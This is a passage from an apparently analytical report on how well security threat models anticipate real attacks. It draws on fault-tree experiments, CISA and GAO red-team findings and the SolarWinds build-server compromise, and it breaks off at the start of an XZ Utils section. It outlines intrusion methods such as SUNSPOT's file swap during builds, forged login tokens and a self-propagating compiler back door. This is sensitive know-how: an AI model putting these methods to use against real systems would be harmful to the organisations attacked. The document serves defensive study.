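Schneier advised analysts to show an attack tree to other people, who might see what the author had forgotten. An experiment on fault trees suggests that this works less well than one would hope. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) presented different versions of a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some versions left out whole branches, while others changed the amount of detail or split one branch into two.

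The main result in *Fault trees* was that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Removing branches from a tree should increase the share of failures that readers assign to "all other" causes. If the removed branches account for 40% of failures and "all other" for 10%, readers of the shortened tree should assign 50% to "all other". In practice they assign less, so the remaining branches look more important than they are.

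Adding detail to a tree had little effect on readers' judgements, but splitting a branch in two made them consider the same problem more important. An analyst who divides phishing into several branches and puts bribery in one may therefore unintentionally lead colleagues to worry more about phishing.

A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested three explanations for the low estimates. Readers might trust the tree because they trust whoever made it. They might find the branches ambiguous and think a cause from a missing branch belongs under one that remains. Or they might judge how likely other causes are by how easily examples come to mind, and the tree gives no examples for the missing branches. The experiment found that this last effect was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity sometimes added to it.

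The participants in the 1978 study judged an existing tree of car faults, which is different from searching a security model for gaps. A reviewer whose job is to find omissions may well do better. Even so, it seems safer for a colleague to write a separate list before seeing the model, so that its branches do not limit what comes to mind.

### Estimating what is on neither list

The overlap between two separate lists also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then calculate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

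Suppose one team lists 30 valid threats and another team, working separately, lists 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 threats, or 40%. If it was equally good at finding the threats that the first team missed, its 24 threats are 40% of the total, and the total is 60. Together, the teams listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 threats, so an estimated 18 are on neither list. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common.

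The counts that Tuma and colleagues published make it possible to try this on real teams. The estimates in the table are not theirs.

| | Truck company | Self-driving company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary STRIDE team | 12 | 40 |
| Risk-first team | 13 | 32 |
| On both lists | 6 | 14 |
| Found by at least one team | 19 | 58 |
| Estimated total | 26 | 91 |
| Estimated on neither list | 7 | 33 |

On these estimates, the truck company's teams had a recall of 46% and 50%, and the self-driving company's teams 44% and 35%. Three of the four are somewhat higher than the students' average of 36%, but recall was measured differently for the students, and the counts are small. If the truck teams had shared five threats instead of six, the estimated total would have been 31, and with seven it would have been 22.

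The calculation also assumes that the second team is just as likely to find a threat whether or not the first team found it. This is seldom true, because some threats are more obvious than others. For example, a system might have 100 threats, of which 30 are obvious and 70 obscure. If each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one, each would list about 31 threats, with about 20 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 48, less than half the true number. The overlap also can't be used to estimate how many threats neither team could have thought of. Teams that work for the same company or use the same textbook are likely to share such blind spots, and two lists written by the same language model probably do too.

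Other errors push the estimate up. The teams at each company used different methods, so they may have examined different parts of the diagram and produced lists that overlapped less than two STRIDE lists would. Tuma and colleagues also counted two threats as the same only if their location, category and description all matched, and a looser standard would have produced more matches. The figures of 7 and 33 could therefore be too high or too low. For two teams with similar training and the same method, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so an estimate of 18 missing threats gives the organisation good reason to keep looking.

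### Where threat modelling has done well

Scandariato and colleagues also saw STRIDE help teams notice requirements they had missed. Before using it, the four teams in the third year were explicitly asked to write security requirements for logging in and for access to data, but all four neglected logging in. After the STRIDE analysis, they called for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. They also considered how a customer could tell the real system from a fake one. No comparison group took a second look without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

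Stevens and colleagues (2018) studied threat modelling with 25 practitioners at New York City Cyber Command. According to Mbaka and Tuma, the participants learned Center of Gravity, a risk-first technique borrowed from military strategy, and their results were very accurate. High accuracy means few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many threats the participants missed. The student teams had also been right about four times out of five while missing most of the catalogue.

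*Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, by Fraile, Ford and colleagues, modelled a cash machine at a petrol station and compared the resulting tree with crime figures. The tree included defences as well as attacks, and a team of four took six days to build it. The part about attackers who connect their own device to the machine alone contained 900 attack paths.

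To check the tree, the team calculated the likelihood of card skimming, in which a thief copies cards with a hidden reader. An expert estimated a 0.85 probability that a thief could install the reader, and assumed that the thief could then certainly clone a card. Together, the defences had a 0.68 probability of stopping the attack. The calculated likelihood was 0.85 × 1.0 × (1 − 0.68) = 0.272, close to the team's earlier estimate of about 0.3 from historical data and industry surveys.

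The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure was partly designed to produce it. If the calculated figure was far from the historical one, the team would revise the tree or the input values and try again. The result also depends heavily on the expert's estimates. The 0.68 combines two working defences, chip cards at 0.2 and contactless use at 0.6. If the expert had put contactless use at 0.5, the likelihood of skimming would have been 0.34, so changing one estimate by 0.1 moves the result by more than the difference between the calculated and historical figures.

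A match of this kind also cannot show that the tree is complete. If the team had overlooked a way to skim cards, slightly higher values for the listed steps could have made up for it. The team had started from the categories in industry reports on cash-machine crime, so the tree was likely to include the crimes that banks already knew about. This is useful to a bank that faces the same kinds of theft repeatedly, but it helps less against a method that nobody has yet reported.

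Even so, starting from past incidents is better than starting from nothing, and many organisations don't do it. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations. Two said incident responders would be particularly useful at threat-modelling sessions because they know which weaknesses intruders exploit, but responders rarely have time to attend. The specialists also said that development teams are mostly left to act on the results themselves, with little systematic follow-up, and that penetration tests tend to find problems those teams had not resolved.

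## Red-team exercises on government networks and weapon systems

Published reports on red-team tests of US government systems sometimes record what the system's owner already knew when the testers got in. The main reports come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). CISA tests federal agencies and, on request, operators of infrastructure such as water supplies, while GAO audits federal departments for Congress.

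### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023, a CISA red team attacked a large federal civilian agency without warning its defenders. Only a few people at the agency, known as trusted agents, knew about the test. In this kind of test, which CISA calls SILENTSHIELD, the team imitates a foreign state's spies for several months, then works with the defenders on what went wrong. CISA published the team's route in 2024 without naming the agency.

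The team first got in by exploiting a publicly known flaw in a web server, in a part of the network that ran the Solaris operating system. The agency had left the flaw unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents about it, but the agency took over two weeks to install the available patch and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers. CISA found that an unknown third party had also exploited the flaw.

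On the Solaris machines, the team found old backup files that any user could read. They contained a scrambled password for an administrator's account, and the password was weak enough to guess. That account gave the team access to much of the Solaris network. The team got into the rest with the account of a vulnerability scanner, which regularly logged in to every machine in a way that let them capture its password. An analyst who builds an attack graph from such a scanner's results could easily forget to include the scanner itself as a way in.

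Without passwords, the team could not get from there into the agency's Windows network, so it sent phishing emails to employees who often dealt with the public. One employee opened a malicious file. From that person's computer, the team found a password list that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the listed accounts had extensive administrative rights, and nobody had changed their passwords in over eight years. The team used these accounts to work up to full control of the Windows network. It could then reach the agency's most sensitive servers, none of which had noticeable extra protection.

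The agency's network also had trust relationships with several other federal organisations' networks, meaning that one network accepted some of another's accounts. The team found an account with a weak password at one partner, but the account lacked the privileges to go further. That partner trusted a second partner, where the team found a powerful account with another weak password and used it to gain access to a computer. CISA says that such paths between organisations "are rarely identified or tested" in regular assessments, because of divided ownership, legal agreements and suppliers who reveal little about their systems. An attack graph of the agency's own machines would not have included either partner.

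After five months, the red team revealed itself to the agency's security operations centre, the staff who watch for intrusions. The centre did not appear to be investigating the attack. The agency's security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, including the original phishing program, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators had also spent weeks looking into strange activity on the Solaris network without the operations centre knowing. The red team watched them and re-established its access elsewhere.

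### What the agency took for granted

The agency has not published a threat model, so this route counts as "not known from the public record". But CISA recorded several beliefs that proved wrong.

The defenders did not monitor one type of outgoing traffic because they thought their parent organisation was doing so. Their identity management system, which controls how people use accounts, blocked some common ways of misusing stolen credentials, but the red team got around it partly by using accounts that nobody had enrolled in it. In their report on the first break-in, the agency's forensic staff considered only the vulnerable servers and did not allow for an intruder spreading from them.

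An analyst with these beliefs could have drawn an attack tree with all the right branches and still marked several as closed to attackers, much as Van Landuyt and Joosen's participants excluded threats by assumption.

Earlier internal red teams had contributed to the problem, because the agency's defenders had become used to catching the particular methods those teams used. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules.

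### CISA's other published assessments

The 2022 test of a large infrastructure organisation went much the same way, although CISA described the organisation's security as mature. The team got in by phishing, took control of the Windows network and moved between sites. The defenders hardly reacted, even when the team staged 13 events to provoke a response, such as sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data. CISA wrote in its summary that the defenders detected nothing, but its list of the events includes at least one case where somebody isolated a computer and sent it for examination. The team did not reach either of its two final targets. A request for a second login code blocked it at one, and it ran out of time at the other, although its plan looked workable.

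CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a red-team exercise at another infrastructure organisation. The team's phishing failed because of a technical control it had not discovered. The team then found an old, unpatched service with a known flaw and, beside it, a web shell, a small program that lets somebody run commands on a server from outside. The web shell was probably left over from an earlier programme of security testing by outsiders. CISA found that the organisation's defenders had already reported the unpatched flaw, but its leaders had given the repair a low priority. The defenders did not know about the web shell.

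The defenders later removed much of the red team's access, but only after CISA had officially notified them of the flaw and the web shell. Their response therefore doesn't show that they would have caught a real intruder without that notice. The team reached several sensitive business systems but found no path to the network that held the industrial equipment.

CISA published two more tests in August 2026. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes a government organisation that missed the intrusion and a water organisation that isolated each of the first three compromised computers within 20 minutes. The government organisation's software had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms obscured them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the organisation also had several security operations centres whose staff did not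 communicate with each other.

After the water organisation shut the team out, its staff gave the team access to a computer so that the test could continue. The team then took control of the Windows network and reached cloud systems, but the defenders caught it again at a gateway to the industrial equipment. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA identified no previously unknown software flaw at either organisation. The weaknesses were in configuration, credentials and permissions, which an owner can check.

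Neither organisation restricted where and how the accounts that its programs use could log in to its cloud systems. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) adds that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation use this safeguard. Some may have considered it and decided against it, but if all of them overlooked it, comparing their threat models would not reveal the gap.

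### Weapon systems with weaknesses already on file

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covers tests that the Department of Defense ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems under development. Mostly using fairly simple tools, testers found that nearly all the major programmes they tested had flaws that could endanger the mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

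The owners already knew about some of these weaknesses. In one test, the programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to gain control. Officials said that they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified. GAO gives these as examples, so they do not show how common the problem was across the department.

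GAO also interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes, which it did not choose as a representative sample. Many said their systems were secure and cited the security controls they had applied, though some of these systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. A list of controls shows what the designers tried to block, but the testers routinely defeated controls that were badly set up. For instance, one system restricted what each type of user could do but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

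Other officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that testers face more limits on time and money than a real adversary does, and that the extra information helps make up for those limits. This reply is persuasive for a foreign spy service, which could spend years learning about a weapon, but less so for an attacker with modest skills and no inside knowledge.

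Operators also often failed to notice the attacks. One intrusion alarm correctly flagged the testers, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the system's operators suspected nothing because it often crashed for no apparent reason.

### Unlisted routes and routes left open

These tests make it possible to separate some weaknesses that the owner had on record from others that the owner had missed.

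| Test | What the red team used | What the owner knew beforehand | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weapon system | Weaknesses from a list of 20 | An earlier assessment had identified them; the programme had fixed one | Listed but not acted on |
| Second weapon system | Ten weaknesses | Earlier assessments had identified them | Listed but not acted on |
| Infrastructure organisation (published 2024) | Unpatched service | Its own defenders had reported the flaw | Listed but not acted on |
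| Infrastructure organisation (published 2024) | Leftover web shell | The defenders did not know it existed | Step missing from a listed branch |
| Federal agency (2023) | Unpatched Solaris server | A patch existed, but it is unclear whether the agency had noted the flaw | Not known from the public record |
| Federal agency (2023) | Links through partner organisations | It is unclear whether anyone had considered them as a route | Not known from the public record |

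Three of the four rows with an answer are cases of "listed but not acted on", but this is weak evidence of how common each kind of miss is. Auditors can find a reported weakness in existing documents, but they learn that nobody had thought of a route only if the defenders admit that it surprised them.

A list of weaknesses also does not show the paths an attacker could take through them. The leaders of the infrastructure organisation knew about the unpatched service but, according to CISA, misjudged how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. From that web server, the team reached a shared drive with files from hundreds of users, found passwords and keys there, and controlled the Windows network about two weeks after getting in. The leaders might have fixed the flaw if a good attack graph had shown them where it led, but the graph could have done this only if somebody had entered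 the shared drive and its credentials into the model. A scanner that looks for published flaws may not report those.

Better modelling would have done little for the first weapon system. Its programme office already had the list and said it had a solution, so it mainly needed someone to check that the contractor had made the repairs.

### DARPA's experiments with written predictions

Around 2000, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran experiments that were closer to a test of a threat model. *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) explains that each experiment tested a carefully formulated hypothesis. In many of them, a red team took part in every phase and helped to produce the data. An abstract on Sciweavers, a directory of research papers, reports over a dozen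 such laboratory experiments with live red teams.

A later DARPA programme, OASIS Dem/Val, aimed to build a military information system that would keep working during an attack. DARPA's *ORGANICALLY ASSURED AND SURVIVABLE INFORMATION SYSTEMS (OASIS) DEMONSTRATION AND VALIDATION (DEM/VAL) PROGRAM* (2002) set out requirements for a red team in both the validation plan and the final demonstration. Sanders describes demanding targets for one such system, which passes information between programs. It had to maintain all its critical functions under sustained attack by a top-grade red team with three months to plan, and detect 95% of large-scale attacks within ten minutes. The designers were to support their case with logical arguments, experiments and a working model of the design, then use models to decide which parts of the finished system to test hardest.

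These targets concern how well a defence holds up, whether or not its designers predicted the attack. They therefore give no recall figure to compare with the 15% from the Swedish exercise.

Fisher (2025) says that skilled red teams could not compromise a platform hardened under DARPA's High Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme. The programme used formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. This is good evidence that careful design can close routes to intruders. But such a proof, like the completeness check for attack trees, applies only to the system as described, and the red teams might have succeeded with more time.

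### What red teams cannot imitate

The most obvious difference between a red team and a real intruder is how much time they have. Defence officials told GAO that most of their cybersecurity assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with a system. For comparison, GAO cites an attack it dates to 2014, in which the intruders who stole personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management were in the agency's networks for at least 14 months.

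With so little time, testers look for the easiest or most effective way in and leave others unexplored. If the owner closes that route, the next test may find another that had been there all along.

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has repeatedly raised the problem of short exercises. In its fiscal year 2017 summary, DOT&E noted that an exercise of about five days was barely long enough to check that troops were ready for their ordinary missions, so commands usually trained with few realistic cyber attacks. By fiscal year 2023, DOT&E was also running campaigns outside the exercises, which could include red-team work before an exercise began.

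Skill and staffing are harder to fix. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2018 reported a growing number of cases in which a red team needed more time to reach its objectives, which could be a sign of better defences. The fiscal year 2019 edition reported a widening gap between the department's red teams and the capabilities of hostile states, so defenders may have improved relative to the red teams but not relative to those states. Two years later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* described the red teams as overstretched and unable to routinely imitate the most capable states.

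The rules of a test exclude some routes. An employer can hardly authorise a red team to bribe or blackmail its staff, and a team that broke into a supplier would be attacking a company that had not agreed to the test. In the assessments described above, CISA's teams got in through phishing, badly maintained servers or access that the owner gave them, and never through a bribed employee, a tampered device or a supplier's software update.

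GAO found similar exclusions in the weapon tests. One system used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks as a way in, and none of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The intruders at the Office of Personnel Management, who had no such restrictions, logged in with a contractor's credentials.

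## SolarWinds: a malicious update from a trusted vendor

Red-team tests show little about what happens when a supplier delivers software containing a back door. In 2020, Russian spies hid one in Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, unknowingly signed the altered program and sent it to thousands of customers as a routine update. Orion has to log in to much of a network to monitor it, so the back door gave the intruders an excellent starting position.

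### How the intruders reached Orion's customers

Much of the public detail about the break-in at SolarWinds comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, which later sued the company. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the intruders logged in to SolarWinds' virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access, in January 2019. They used a device that SolarWinds did not manage and a local administrator account. The SEC could not confirm any earlier access but accepts that they may have got in before then by another route. SolarWinds said in May 2021 that it had not established how they first got in.

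*SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*, by Friedlander, Lewis and colleagues, summarizes the next stage as described in the SEC's original complaint. The intruders switched off antivirus software, copied source code and over 7 million emails from more than 70 employees, and spent months studying the network. They then inserted harmless code into Orion as a trial. Nobody noticed, and in February 2020 they began inserting malicious code, according to the law firm BCLP.

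They did this on the build server, the machine that turns programmers' source code into the program customers install. CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds hired, described the intruders' tool in *SUNSPOT* (2021). The tool ran on the build server and watched for the start of a build. When the server began to build Orion, the tool went through three steps:

1. It checked that the source file it was about to replace was the version it expected, since a mismatch could have made the build fail and brought developers to investigate.
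2. It swapped that file for a copy containing the back door.
3. It waited for the build to finish and put the original file back.

A developer who read the stored source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished program with its digital certificate. A valid signature shows that a particular company signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, and both were true of the altered Orion.

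The back door stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation, according to FireEye, the security company that later discovered it. The back door then sent the intruders messages disguised as the usage data that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

The SEC says that SolarWinds delivered the altered versions to more than 18,000 customers, but SolarWinds said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that as many as 18,000 were at risk. The intruders went further at relatively few of them, including dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices*. Even 200 victims would be about 1% of the customers who received the back door.

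At some of these victims, the intruders went on to forge login tokens. In many organisations, a server on the premises checks an employee's password and second login code, then issues a signed token that cloud services accept as proof of identity. The intruders stole the server's signing key, which let them create valid tokens for any employee and read email in the cloud without a password or code. The security company CyberArk had described this technique in 2017 under the name Golden SAML. (In the later Storm-0558 intrusion, the stolen key belonged to Microsoft itself.)

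Two customers came close to discovering the back door earlier. A federal agency saw suspicious activity by Orion in spring 2020, and a security firm reported something similar that October. SolarWinds investigated the agency's report without finding the cause. According to the SEC, the company's head of security, Timothy Brown, thought that either an attacker was already in the agency's systems or somebody was trying to use Orion in a larger attack. When the security firm asked whether SolarWinds had seen such activity before, an employee said no, then wrote to a colleague, "[W]ell I just lied."

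FireEye began investigating after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. They called the employee, who knew nothing about it. FireEye eventually traced the intrusion to Orion, told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020 and published its findings the next day. In April 2021, the US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

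### Threat modelling at SolarWinds

SolarWinds said on its website that it followed a secure development lifecycle, a set of practices, originally from Microsoft, for building security into software throughout its development. Threat modelling is one of these practices, and the company's internal policy listed it. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023 for misleading investors about this and other security practices. Its amended complaint quotes several internal documents on threat modelling:

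- In May 2018, an engineering manager wrote that "we are just barely beginning to understand" how teams would do it.
- In July 2019, a review of several key products for managed service providers, which are companies that run other firms' networks, found no threat modelling "as part of any process". The one exception was the engineering of a backup product.
- Another 2019 assessment, against a US government list of security controls, described threat modelling as a "[p]rogram in the works".
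- In December 2019, a review of a different product for managed service providers again found no threat modelling, this time without an exception.

These are one party's allegations, based on selected documents, and neither review covered Orion. They make it more likely that Orion's developers also neglected threat modelling, but practices can differ between divisions. The reviews also found that most of the products lacked proper documentation of how data moved through them, which an analyst would need to draw a STRIDE diagram.

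The complaint does name one part of Orion, the Orion Improvement Program, which collects usage data. In June 2020, while SolarWinds was looking into the federal agency's report, an engineer asked whether the secure-development process covered this component. A colleague replied that he didn't believe it did, and Brown later confirmed this under oath. The engineer was worried partly because the component used a code library with a publicly known flaw.

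The back door disguised its messages as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program. But the intruders inserted it on the build server, and making the program more secure would not have kept them off that server. Even a thorough threat model of Orion might have omitted the server, because analysts who draw a STRIDE diagram of a product can easily leave the machine that builds it outside the system boundary.

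The SEC's evidence about the VPN is more specific. In June 2018, a network engineer warned that the VPN accepted devices the company did not manage. He later said that someone who exploited this "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late." According to the SEC, the intruders got in this way seven months after the warning. Friedlander and colleagues add that the engineer raised the problem with Brown again in 2020, when the intruders were already inside.

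They also mention that in 2019 an outsider told SolarWinds that the password to one of its critical servers was publicly available, and that somebody could use it to infect the company's software updates. This warning came before the first malicious update, but it concerned a different route. Changing the password would not have removed the intruders' access to the build server.

SolarWinds replied in court that it had told investors its systems "are vulnerable" to "sophisticated nation-state" actors, and that publishing details of its weaknesses would have helped attackers. That may be a fair point about what investors need to know, but the warning is too broad to count as anticipating the path the intruders used.

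### How the case ended

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims. The rest concerned the security statement on the company's website. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes these as claims about access controls and passwords. *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that the claim about secure development also survived, but that the judge discussed only access controls and passwords in detail. The decision did not establish that any of the allegations were true, because a judge at this stage asks only whether they would amount to a violation of the law if they were.

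In a later joint statement of undisputed facts with SolarWinds, the SEC acknowledged that the company had carried out vulnerability, regression and penetration testing, as well as product security assessments. SolarWinds called the acknowledgment "a remarkable change of tune" when it asked for judgment without a trial in April 2025, according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

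This admission weakens the SEC's broader portrayal of a company that ignored secure development, but it doesn't establish whether SolarWinds did threat modelling. The four practices are those SolarWinds had named on its website, which did not mention threat modelling. The SEC had argued only that a company claiming to follow a secure development lifecycle implied that it did some. The absence of threat modelling from the agreed facts is therefore not evidence that SolarWinds did none.

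The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it never took effect. On 20 November 2025, the SEC dropped the remaining claims "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring them again. The SEC said in its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) that it was doing so "in the exercise of its discretion". The case ended without a court deciding whether the internal documents accurately described the company's threat modelling.

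### What customers took for granted

No customer appears to have published a threat model that covers Orion, but customers' security questionnaires give some evidence of how they treated it. Many customers sent these to suppliers before buying or renewing software. In a 2017 presentation quoted by the SEC, SolarWinds said that programs installed on a customer's premises "face less scrutiny" and often needed only yes-or-no answers. Customers who bought its cloud services wanted detailed answers. Orion was generally installed on the customer's premises, where it stored the passwords to much of the network.

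SolarWinds often answered these questionnaires with the same security statement that the SEC later challenged. Even an accurate reply would have described the company's intended practices, and SolarWinds could not have reported an intruder it had not noticed.

The Government Accountability Office published an audit of 23 federal agencies two days after FireEye's announcement. It had checked them for seven basic practices in managing the risks of purchased technology, including a procedure for detecting compromised products before installing them. None of the agencies had fully adopted all seven, and 14 had adopted none. The auditors finished their checks before the attack became public, so hindsight did not affect their choice of practices. But they were checking for formal procedures, and an agency without one could still have thought about the risk.

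SolarWinds also advised customers to exclude Orion's folders from antivirus scans, because scanning could interfere with the program. This advice is common for software of this kind, and a scan would probably have missed a new back door with a valid signature anyway. But customers who followed the advice had one less way to notice a problem in a program with unusually extensive access.

Customers had good reasons to trust signed updates. They could not read Orion's source code, and security experts tell organisations to install updates quickly. An administrator who refused every update would have avoided this back door but kept the flaws that the updates fixed.

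However, a customer could be safe from the back door without detecting it. In a 2021 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, the acting head of CISA, Brandon Wales, agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralised the malware. CISA had seen victims with such a firewall where the back door tried and failed to contact the intruders, and no further intrusion followed. Wales cautioned that this blocking is not practical for every organisation. Still, an analyst who asked what an intruder could do with control of the Orion server might have recommended such a firewall without working out how the intruder would gain that control.

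### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Security researchers had described the main idea behind the SolarWinds attack decades earlier. The intruders were certainly patient and careful, and SolarWinds called the attack "extraordinarily sophisticated" in court. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a study for the US Air Force, examined how an attacker could plant a back door, or hidden way in, in an operating system before it reached its users. The attacker could intercept and alter an update on its way to the customer, or send out his own with forged stationery. The study also described a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code, which would insert another back door into the operating system whenever the compiler processed that system's code.

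Thompson (1984) developed the compiler attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. He then made the compiler copy the whole attack into any new version of itself, and deleted the malicious code from the source. The source code of both programs then looked clean, but each new compiler still contained the attack. SUNSPOT was simpler, because it swapped a file instead of changing the compiler, but it also left the stored source code looking clean.

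By 2017, intruders were using the kind of attack that researchers had demonstrated. They put a back door into updates of M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many companies in Ukraine, and in June they used it to spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies around the world. In August, the makers of CCleaner, a program for tidying up Windows computers, unknowingly released a version with a back door and a valid signature. About 2.27 million people installed it. The intruders sent a second piece of malware to only about 40 computers, at technology and telecommunications companies.

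CCleaner is the closer precedent. In both cases, the intruders tampered with a program before its maker signed it, distributed it to a very large number of customers and then chose a few of them for further attack. The year after the CCleaner attack, MITRE included supply-chain compromise in ATT&CK. In September 2020, months after customers began receiving the altered Orion, Brown wrote in a blog post that experts had increasingly stressed the dangers of the software supply chain "[o]ver the past few years".

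These documents strongly suggest that a malicious update from a software supplier was foreseeable, but they do not show that anybody had singled out Orion's build server. An analyst in 2019 could have applied the CCleaner case to every supplier of the organisation's software, but a large organisation has hundreds. The analyst would have needed a way to choose among them, such as ranking products by how much of the network they could reach. A network monitoring tool like Orion would have ranked near the top.

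The classification is different for the vendor and the customers:

| Whose model | Step | Evidence from before the step | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Entry through the VPN | An engineer had reported the weakness, according to the SEC | Listed but not acted on, if the allegation is right |
| SolarWinds | Tampering on the build server | No threat model of Orion or its build server is public | Not known from the public record |
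| Customers | Signed update with a back door | Their models are not public, but many had no procedure for checking such products | Assumed away, judging by their practice |
| Customers | Forged login tokens | CyberArk had published the technique, but customers' models are not public | Not known from the public record |

The third row is an inference about customers as a group. For any particular customer, the answer is "not known from the public record". Some may have considered the risk of a malicious update and accepted it.

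### Would in-toto or SLSA have stopped it?

When the intruders made their trial insertion, *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) had already described a defence against tampering during software production. The owner of a software project writes and signs a plan that lists each production step, who may carry it out, and which files should go in and come out. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing a fingerprint of each file before and after the step. Before installation, the customer's computer compares the records with the plan. If somebody altered a file between two steps, the fingerprints do not match and the installation stops.

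Torres-Arias and colleagues, who designed in-toto, checked it against 30 supply-chain compromises from 2010 to 2019. They estimated that three real deployments would have caught between 83% and 100% of the attacks. This estimate is a kind of recall, measured by the designers on attacks they already knew about. It assumes that each project has written its plan correctly and that customers check it.

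The SolarWinds attack would have been difficult for in-toto to detect. SUNSPOT replaced the source file after the build had started and restored it afterwards, so a record made at the start would have shown the correct source code. The build server would then have signed a record of the altered program as the product of that code. The files would have matched at every step because the tampering took place within a step. A project can guard against this by requiring two separate machines to run the same build and produce identical results. The in-toto design allows this rule, but the project has to include it in the plan.

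In June 2021, six months after FireEye's discovery, Google announced SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of requirements for producing software securely. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three levels for builds. At level 1, each program comes with a record of how it was built and from what source. At level 2, a dedicated build service creates and signs that record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

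| Step in the intrusion | Would SLSA 1.0 have blocked it? |
|---|---|
| Logging in through the VPN | No, because the levels do not cover the company's general network |
| Keeping SUNSPOT on the build server | Possibly at level 3, since fresh machines for each build would have forced the intruders to take over the service that creates them |
| Swapping the source file during a build | Not if they controlled that service, which would still have signed a record naming the correct source |
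| Getting customers to install the update | No, because the signature and the build record would both have passed the customer's checks |
| Forging login tokens | No, because this happened in the customers' own systems |

SLSA's developers use SolarWinds as an example and claim only that the higher levels make a build service harder to compromise. That would have helped somewhat, but these intruders had spent months studying the network before they changed any code. The three levels also assume that the build service's operator is trustworthy, so the trusted component is now the build service rather than the whole vendor. This is an improvement, because one well-guarded service is easier to defend than an entire company.

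An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level, dropped from version 1.0, that called for reproducible builds where possible. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. A second build on a separate, uncompromised machine would have exposed SUNSPOT, because the two programs would have differed. Since the attack, SolarWinds has built its software in several separate environments and compared the results. Customers cannot do this check without the source code, so they have to trust the company to do it. Matching builds also do not rule out every back door. If both machines used Thompson's compiler, they would produce the same compromised program. The builds would also match if a trusted maintainer had hidden the back door in the released source files, as happened with XZ Utils.

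## XZ Utils and later supplier compromises

XZ Utils allows a cleaner test of a threat model than SolarWinds, because researchers had published an attack tree for this kind of intrusion before it began. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in two versions of Linux, Debian and Ubuntu, use it. The project is open source, so anyone can read the code and suggest changes, but only its maintainers can accept them and publish releases. In March 2024, a software engineer discovered that one of the maintainers had put a back door into two releases.

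### The trees that came first

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues built two attack trees largely from real attacks. They identified 469 malicious packages (reusable software that other programs download) and obtained the code of 174, published between 2015 and 2019. They assigned each attack to a branch, adding a new branch if none fitted, and did the same with attacks and weaknesses that other researchers had described.

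One tree covers how an attacker gets malicious code into software that others depend on. A simplified version looks like this:

- Get malicious code into other people's software (OR)
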